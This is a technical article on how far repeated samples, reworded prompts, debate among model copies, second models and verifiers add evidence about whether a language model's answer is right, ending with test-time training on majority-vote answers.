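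| Temperature | Loss with voting (MATH) | Loss in coverage (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.1 | 7.2% | 4.2% |

Both tasks work best at a middle temperature, but the best temperature for coverage is slightly higher. Coverage needs only one correct sample, so more variety can help even if it brings more wrong samples. The two tasks also differ in subject, which may explain part of the gap. The best temperature also varied by model, from around 0.5 to 0.7 for general models to around 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned for the task.

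Voting does not work at any temperature if the model is too weak for the task. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, took votes over 50 samples. For OLMo-3-7B, voting at a temperature of 0.7 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 77.7%. But when the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B classified chemical reactions, voting scored at most 6.9% at any temperature, while always naming the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

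They also created variety by adding a random number to each token's score and keeping those numbers fixed for every step and every question. Unlike temperature, this can change which token ranks first. They made many such variants, tested them on 200 problems with known answers, and let the best 50 vote. OLMo reached 81.3% on MATH-500 this way. Part of that gain may come from the selection, because the known answers provide information that samples alone don't contain.

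### Do different temperatures solve different problems?

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that some hard problems can be solved only at certain temperatures. They tested four small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. For each question, they drew 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one answer at 0. Coverage over all temperatures was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at 0.6.

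That comparison gives the mixed temperatures about twelve times as many samples. A fairer comparison used one model, Qwen3-4B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Raising the number of samples at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 produced correct answers to more problems, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and classified those answers as lucky guesses. Spreading the samples over different temperatures gained 6.67 points, or two problems.

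This is some evidence that varying the temperature adds more than drawing extra samples, but two problems are very few, and chance could easily produce the same pattern. In the paper's example, the model solved one AIME problem in two of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, all 1,024 samples at 0.9 would still fail about 14% of the time. Also, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text has some probability at any temperature above 0, so "solvable only at 0.7" means that success at other temperatures is too rare to show up in the samples.

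The gains in coverage are useful only with a verifier that can pick out the correct samples. Wu and colleagues used answer keys and automatic tests to do this. The average accuracy of a single sample was nearly the same at every temperature. An answer that appears twice in 1,024 samples has almost no chance of winning a vote.

They did use voting to stop sampling early on easy questions. Sampling stopped once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and all the temperatures favoured the same answer. This saved between 27% and 46% of the computation, depending on the model, and usually reduced coverage only slightly. But for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM, a set of questions about what characters in a story believe, coverage fell from 55.0% to 42.0%, probably because sampling stopped on many questions where every temperature favoured the same wrong answer.

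*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (November 2026) reports that most applications still use one temperature, although earlier results suggested that mixing several should work much better.

### Too much heat

High temperatures reduce accuracy because a model's vocabulary contains far more bad continuations than good ones. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 others. By the formula above, the right token's probability falls to 0.88 at a temperature of 1.2, 0.37 at 1.5 and 0.04 at 2. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, but the example shows why accuracy can hold steady as the temperature first rises and then collapse.

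Mistakes also compound, because the model continues from what it has already written. Du and colleagues represent this with a simple simulation in which each bad token roughly doubles a small chance that the next one is bad, and each good token lowers that chance again. The text usually recovers unless the temperature is above a certain point, where errors accumulate faster than the model can correct them. Du and colleagues found a similarly sharp change in real models and used it to choose a temperature without an answer key. Their method finds the point where the entropy of the next token starts to rise much faster, and the temperatures it chose gave accuracy on MATH within 0.3% of the best, on average.

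Most systems also limit the damage from a higher temperature by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. *Min-p*, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 80%, min-p discards any token below 8%.

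In the example with 50,000 bad tokens, top-p and min-p both keep only the right token at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, top-p keeps about 45,000 bad tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9, while min-p still keeps none. Min-p also starts keeping bad tokens at a temperature of about 6.7.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, found the same order of failure on GSM8K, where Llama-3-8B lost accuracy faster with top-p than with min-p. It scored about 76% with top-p and 75% with min-p at a temperature of 1, 47% and 63% at 2, and 2.5% and 29% at 3. Qwen3-4B was much more robust and still scored about 92% with either rule at 3. The paper's own rule chooses which tokens to keep before applying the temperature, so a higher temperature can't admit more tokens. With this rule, Llama's accuracy stayed between 74% and 78% even at a temperature of 10.

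At ordinary temperatures, the choice of cut-off seems to matter less. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalysed the human ratings behind the claim that min-p consistently produces better text. Only one of the twelve comparisons supported that claim after correction for multiple testing.

A cut-off can also discard a right answer. Ding and colleagues warn that this may happen with obscure facts, where the right token can have a probability as low as the noise. Whenever that token falls below the cut-off, its probability becomes exactly zero, so more samples at the same settings won't include it, although a very large number of samples without a cut-off eventually would.

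## Do reworded questions and further rounds of thought count as new evidence?

A reworded question can give new evidence, because a model that repeats one answer to the original wording may answer differently to another. Rewording can expose a mistake caused by the phrasing or layout of a prompt, but not one the model makes under every phrasing. Debate among copies of one model has usually added little to a vote over their first answers.

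### What changes when the prompt changes

Drawing more samples from one prompt improves the estimate of its answer distribution, while rewording the prompt samples from a different distribution. The same weights produce both distributions, so no amount of rewording can reveal a fact that the model never learned.

For a numerical question, changing the wording splits the systematic error into two parts: the model's average error over all wordings and a shift due to the particular wording. Let B be the square of the average error, W the variance of the shift and D the variance of the random error. If someone averages n samples from each of k wordings, the expected squared error is

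B + W/k + D/(kn).

Suppose B = 1, W = 1 and D = 2. Twenty samples of one wording give an error of 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. One sample of each of twenty wordings gives 1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.15. Adding more wordings cannot bring the error below 1, because B stays the same. The formula assumes that the wordings are equally good and that their shifts tend to cancel out.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) compared the two ways of using extra samples by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the factual accuracy of answers presented in a list. Repeating the request with the list in the same order did not consistently improve the judgments, but making three, five or seven requests with different orders improved them for both models. The paper ran the comparison only once per model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

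Agreement on one prompt can also overstate how stable a model's answer is. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers to questions about which things are in front of or behind others agreed 96.4% of the time when the questions were identical, but only 87.9% of the time when their presentation changed. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning widened this gap from about 7 points to between 20 and 22. The training made the model's answers more consistent in both cases, but the improvement was much larger for identical prompts.

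### Agreement on a position

A model that picks option C in every sample may be responding to the option's position rather than its content. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with correct answers divided equally among the four letters. For each question, Ding took 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders.

Majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for gpt-4.1. Even for mini, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling and 0.19 to 0.41 after), so chance may explain part of the fall. The clearer result is that the majority kept choosing the same content across the different orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for gpt-4.1, which drawing all the samples in one order would not have shown.

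Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was listed there. That can't explain the drop in accuracy, because D was the right answer to a quarter of the questions before shuffling and should have been right about as often afterwards.

An answer that stays the same however the options are ordered may still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tried eight option orders on reproductions of a model called Jev. When a model gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was right between 30% and 66% of the time, depending on the test. Voting across the orders corrected few errors.

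*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* offers indirect evidence that prompts shift which wrong answer a model tends to give. It used the wrong answers from some runs to predict how strongly the samples would agree in another run that reached a wrong majority. For five open-weight models given a fixed prompt, a stable tendency toward particular wrong answers explained essentially all of the agreement. In Ding's data, where each student had written a prompt, it explained 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The different prompts may explain the lower figures, but the models and sampling settings also differed.

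### Prompt multiplicity

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call it *prompt multiplicity* when a model answers equivalent prompts differently. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers. They tested 16 older open-weight models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest average probability per token, with no random sampling, so every change in answer came from the prompt.

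One study put the answer options in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, in 20 different orders. Llama-2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed near 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, yet its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Accuracy held steady because when reordering lost the model right answers on some questions, it gained right answers on others. The share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once, called ambiguity, was at least 50% for five of the six models in the main comparison. It was 31% for the sixth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although that model's accuracy was almost the same as Llama-2's.

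These figures are less bad than they sound, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one of 20 answers differs. If a model gave its usual answer with 97% probability in each order, about 46% of questions would still count as ambiguous.

Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer, and treated an answer as stable if this chance was at least 80%. Most errors on Med-HALT were unstable, but most on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, were stable. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The prompts in this test differed only in the order of six example questions, so a real rewording might still have changed the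 answer.

In the same paper, Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four scores, including the probability of the answer and the model's own verdict on it, on three sets of questions. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

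I think the conclusion goes too far, since six significant differences suggest that the scores are somewhat related to correctness. The conclusion fits TruthfulQA best, where none of the four scores separated right from wrong answers and most errors were stable. The tests also compared averages across models, so they don't show how well a detector would work on individual answers.

### Equivalent and related questions

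When asked repeatedly whether 3691 is a prime number, GPT-3.5 said no each time, though it claimed the factors were 7 and 13 in some samples and 7 and 19 in another. When asked instead whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, use such contradictions to detect errors. The part of their method that needs only one model works as follows:

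1. The model writes ten questions with the same meaning as the original, then checks them and drops any that differ in meaning.
2. It answers each remaining question once.
3. It compares each new question and answer, as a pair, with the original pair. The score is the share of pairs that disagree.

Comparing pairs matters because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"

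Zhang and colleagues compared this with ten ordinary samples of the original question. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on questions about prime numbers, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on questions about US senators. These two tests make the method look better than it is. Every number in the first test was prime, and the researchers had written the false answers themselves. A model that answered "yes, it's prime" to every rewording would have scored perfectly without being able to recognise a prime.

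On two sets of open-ended questions with hand-labelled answers, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. These gains are a more realistic estimate of the benefit. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also lists a successor called MetaQA.

Rewording can also make a correct answer look wrong. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies cases where a model answers the original question correctly but gets a paraphrase wrong. The contradiction then shows that the model's answer is unstable.

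Questions with different meanings can also expose errors if their answers must be consistent with each other. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had models compare pairs of items by date or location. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the true dates are. They fitted a single order to each model's answers and counted the comparisons that conflicted with it. On three sets of dates, 1% to 10% of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons conflicted, as did 4% to 15% of those by OpenAI's o4-mini. Both are reasoning models.

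The absence of contradictions proves much less, because a model's answers can be consistent and still false. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could have a coherent picture of the world in which every country lies at the North Pole.

### Giving each sample a different strategy

Another way to vary the prompt is to suggest different methods for solving the problem. Nitarach (2026) tried this in *Model Capability Dominates* on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, taking a vote over eight samples from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for each problem. With one standard prompt, the vote solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three different mixtures of prompts suggesting strategies such as starting with small cases or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38.

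Nitarach's results show no reliable gain from more diversity. Nitarach concludes that diversity makes performance worse, but each mixture was run only once, and the differences are within the normal variation between runs. Nitarach also argues that the samples' errors were already negatively correlated, but the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1) when the N samples include both right and wrong answers.

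A better explanation is that the alternative strategies were slightly weaker. For three of them, the vote solved 36 to 39 problems when all eight samples used the same strategy. A new prompt can reduce shared error and still lower the score if it makes each sample less accurate.

### Copies that debate

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, their final answers go to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a vote on the first answers, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of nine debate set-ups for each model.

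| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting comes entirely from the arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and this debate scored 76%. Without those questions, both methods average about 73% for Qwen, while voting still leads by about two points for Llama.

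Choi and colleagues use a simple model of belief to explain why debate adds so little. Each copy has a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's count for every copy that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five copies starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. All five read every answer, including their own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so a copy's expected probability of being right after the round is

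(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

A lucky round could raise the probability to 0.8 and an unlucky one could lower it to 0.3, but by the martingale property the average stays the same.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of each copy, and the final vote can still become less accurate. In this example, a vote is right 68% of the time on the first answers and about 67% after one round. The same five answers have influenced every copy, so the copies are more likely to be wrong together.

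The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that a copy reacts only to how many others gave each answer, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. Real debate is meant to let better arguments win, so the theorem can't rule out that it helps.

The experiments are better evidence on that point, because the average accuracy of the copies stayed roughly the same from round to round. In one of the exceptions, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

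They also tried to push the debate towards right answers. When each copy kept any right answer it had once given, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%, but this method requires the answer key. Two practical versions that pulled the copies towards the majority answer instead did better than ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, just below plain voting.

### A model that reviews its own answer

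Asking a model whether an answer is right is a new question, and it can catch mistakes that are easier to check than to avoid. For example, if the model has listed 7 as a factor of 3691, dividing shows that it isn't. But a model that has learned a false date will probably approve it, because it has nothing else to compare the date with.

Ding compared gpt-4.1-mini's agreement rate with its P(True), the probability it gives to its own answer being true, on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19 for P(True) and 0.31 for the agreement rate, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show which is better. Self-review seems to provide some information, since it beat semantic entropy at detecting factual errors in the OpenHalDet comparison.

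Letting a model rewrite answers is riskier than using its verdict as a warning. In one of Choi and colleagues' set-ups, a central copy of the model read all five answers and wrote a new one. On grade-school mathematics problems, this turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Qwen scored 73% after two rounds, compared with 87% for a single answer and 94% for a vote. For Llama, the figures were 64%, 74% and 87%.

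Both of these models are small, and neither was trained to reason at length. Althoubi's comparison included reasoning models. It collected twelve signals of confidence, including the model's assessment of its own answer, and tested seven ways of giving more confident samples more weight in the vote. After correction for multiple testing, weighting was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

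For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but a sign of error with reasoning on.

More thinking doesn't necessarily help either. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who made reasoning models keep thinking past the point where they would normally stop. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. These results give little reason to expect much from self-review, but they don't come from a direct test of whether a current reasoning model can improve a finished answer by rereading it.

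### Which errors each method can vary

| Method | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one prompt | Random slips | Anything the prompt or weights cause consistently |
| Shuffling the options | Preference for a position | Preference for a wrong answer wherever it stands |
| Rewording the question | Mistakes tied to one phrasing | False beliefs that survive every phrasing |
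| Asking related questions | Beliefs that contradict each other | False beliefs that fit together |
| Debate among copies | Slips that another copy's answer corrects | Errors that most copies share |
| Self-review | Mistakes that are easier to check than to avoid | False beliefs that the review also relies on |

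## How much does a second model or an outside check add?

A second model's agreement is usually better evidence than another sample from the first, because the two models often make different mistakes. But models also share many errors, and a vote among several models seldom beats the best of them. A check that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite, can add much more, because it can pick out a right answer even when only a few samples contain it.

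### Errors that a second model does not repeat

Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. On the others, it may have been right, wrong in a different way or inconsistent. Llama is a much larger model, so its greater ability probably explains part of the difference.

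Agreement from such a model can raise the odds considerably. In the earlier example with two kinds of yes/no question, agreement among one model's samples levelled off at odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a second model gives the same answer on 80% of the questions where the agreed answer is right and on 10% of those where it is wrong. If it agrees, the odds rise to

4 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 32 to 1.

If it repeated half of the first model's errors instead, they would rise only to 6.4 to 1.

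Tan and colleagues used a second model to improve error detection. Their cross-model probe works as follows:

1. The first model answers a question, and a probe calculates an error score s₁ from its hidden states.
2. The second model reads the question and that answer, and another probe calculates a score s₂ from the second model's hidden states.
3. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂. The weight λ is the one that works best on a separate set of questions with known answers.

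They tested this on self-consistent errors from four models on two sets of questions. Adding a second model raised the AUROC in all eight cases, from a range of 0.75–0.86 to a range of 0.81–0.93. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, they also compared different second models.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes together |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
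| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the two large models, nearly all the improvement came from using a stronger model, since the first model's probe added little or nothing to theirs. The small Llama is a better test of whether a different model helps, because its probe was slightly worse than the first model's. Combining those two probes still raised the score by 0.02.

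### Disagreement between models as a warning

Comparing the text of the answers is simpler because it doesn't require access to hidden states. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) take the average similarity between a model's own answers and subtract the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models. If a model always gives the same answer, so that its self-similarity is 1, but its similarity to the group is only 0.3, the difference is 0.7. This is a warning sign that self-consistency alone would not reveal.

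One study compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the cross-model difference to the model's own variability raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On short factual questions, adding this difference raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

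The method works best when a question has one right answer, because models that know it will agree. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them doesn't show that either is bad. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but the models may also have shared the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

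### Equal numbers of votes

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated votes from one model with one vote each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On AIME 2024, the four models' vote solved 70.0% of the problems, while a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B solved 43.3%.

That gap could arise because some of the other models are better at mathematics, so Liu also compared panels with the same number of votes and the same average accuracy. Panels of different models still beat one model sampled repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the variety itself helped, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the advantage amounts to four or five of them.

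The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for the effective number of samples, four votes from one model are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and four votes from models in different families are worth about 1.7. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similarly modest difference on estimation questions. Thirty answers from a single model were worth 1.10 independent answers, and thirty answers with the correlation they measured between different models would be worth 1.65.

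### Better models share more of their errors

Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, from a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

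Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure is

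κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

The cause of the trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

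### Ten judges worth three and a half

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to choose the better of two responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten such judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges.

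They also compared several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three strongest judges shared the most errors and had the smallest effective number, yet their majority was the most accurate, since the effective number does not predict a vote's accuracy. (Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, which lowered the score of the ten open-weight judges.)

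On 300 pairs about safety, the same three strong judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority was right 68% of the time. The mixed group did better, at 71%.

### When the panel loses to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

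Shared errors are only part of the explanation, because the models also differed greatly in ability. The weakest was right on 57.7% of the questions and the average model on about 75%, but every model had one vote. The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen random guesses per question would include a right answer on 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer.

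Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the accuracy of the models in a mixture matters more than their variety. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each model on its own, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat repeated answers from the most accurate of the 15 models.

Giving more accurate models more weight can help. If models err independently and a model is right with probability π on a yes/no question, the best weight for its vote is ln[π/(1 − π)]. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the more accurate model can outvote five of the weaker ones.

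Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated such weights for nine small models without an answer key. Their method estimates which answers are probably right, then how often each model gave those answers, and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. A plain vote scored about 63%. Using each model's full answer distribution instead of its top answer added 8.4 points, and weighting the models added another 5.5, bringing the score to 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. The method assumes that models err independently given the true answer, so if most models share a mistake, it may treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

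Researchers can also use known answers to decide how much weight each model gets. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any individual model or simple average.

### Several ways to count a shared error

Studies also report very different rates of shared error because they divide by different totals. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on ten questions and give the same wrong answer on six. The share of errors that coincide is then

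- 60% of the questions that both get wrong
- 30% of the questions that the first model gets wrong
- 6% of all questions.

The two models agree on 76 questions. Their shared answer is right on 70 of them and wrong on six (8%). That error rate is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust an agreed answer.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is a rate of the first kind. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is closer to the second, but it counts only errors that both models repeat consistently. The 87% for Colombian law may be high partly because it could include questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatic.

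Unanimous errors are much rarer when there are more models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong, but all 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of them. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA questions, but they were unanimous on only about 13%, so 23% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

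How often a panel is unanimously wrong also depends on the task. Liu's panel was never unanimously wrong on the AIME problems, which have many possible answers, but it was on 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The number of options can't fully explain the difference, because MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten and GPQA questions only four.

### Corrected and broken answers

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, compared several sources of further evidence on 150 competition mathematics problems. They started with a vote over 16 samples from each of three open-weight reasoning models, then obtained eight new answers from one of the sources in the table. If at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer, it replaced the one chosen by the vote.

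| Source of the new answers | Wrong votes corrected, per 100 | Right votes broken, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | about 0.7 | about 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| A more accurate model | 9.0 | about 0.4 |
| A less accurate model | about 1.2 | about 2.4 |

(The approximate figures follow from the reported override rates and changes in accuracy.)

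More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. When the vote was wrong, the new answers usually didn't agree with each other, and in 31% of cases they agreed on the same wrong answer.

The strongest model corrected the most errors, but using it alone would have been simpler. The weakest model's vote was right 69.6% of the time. Letting the strongest model override it raised accuracy to 83.6%, but the strongest model scored 84.0% with a vote over the same eight answers. No combination was clearly better than the stronger model alone.

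Programs are a partly outside check because the computer does the calculation, but the same model writes them, so they may solve the wrong problem. When Ma and Zhang required six of the eight programs to agree, the programs still corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. In a separate test, running one model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no votes. This suggests that running the programs mattered, but the changes involved only five different problems.

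### What a verifier changes

Across the three models, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one of the 16 samples was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 87.7%, and more samples would raise it further as long as some of them correctly answered questions that the first 16 all got wrong. In the other 12.3% of cases, no sample was right, so no method of selecting among them could have helped.

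Most verifiers are imperfect. Let p be the share of samples that are right, t the share of right samples that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of the samples are right, an accepted answer is right 83% of the time. If 1% are right, an accepted answer is right 17% of the time. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Hard problems need a much stricter verifier because wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

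How a verifier fails depends on what it checks:

- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can miss a bug that appears only on others.
- A proof checker confirms that each step follows, but the formal statement may not match the original question.
- A retrieved source can contradict a false belief, but it may be out of date or irrelevant, or the model may misread it.

Manrique and colleagues cite research in which commercial legal tools that retrieve documents still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

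Using a model trained to score answers can be worse than using no verifier. Liu had four such models choose among 12 answers to each GPQA question. At least one answer was right on 53.0% of the questions, and a plain vote chose a right one on 33.3%. The trained models, most of them specialised in mathematics, chose a right one on 26.8% to 32.3%. Even on MATH problems, three of the four did worse than the vote.

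A general-purpose model used as a judge can approve mistakes that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate.

When several judges vote on whether to accept an answer, a simple majority may not be the best rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose how many approvals to require. The best number depends on how often the judges make the same mistake and on whether accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one.

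## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers?

Training a model on its own majority answers makes it give those answers more often. Accuracy usually rises at first, because a majority vote tends to be right more often than a single sample. But the training also reinforces wrong majority answers, and in long training runs on many questions, the model can end up giving the same answer to every question.

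### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the same questions that they will test it on, without showing it the right answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program takes the most frequent final answer and treats it as correct.
3. The program keeps 32 of the samples. Those that match the majority answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
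4. The training software adjusts the weights so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then produces the samples for the next round. Zuo and colleagues went through the questions 10 times for MATH-500, 30 times for AMC and 80 times for AIME 2024. The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
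|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
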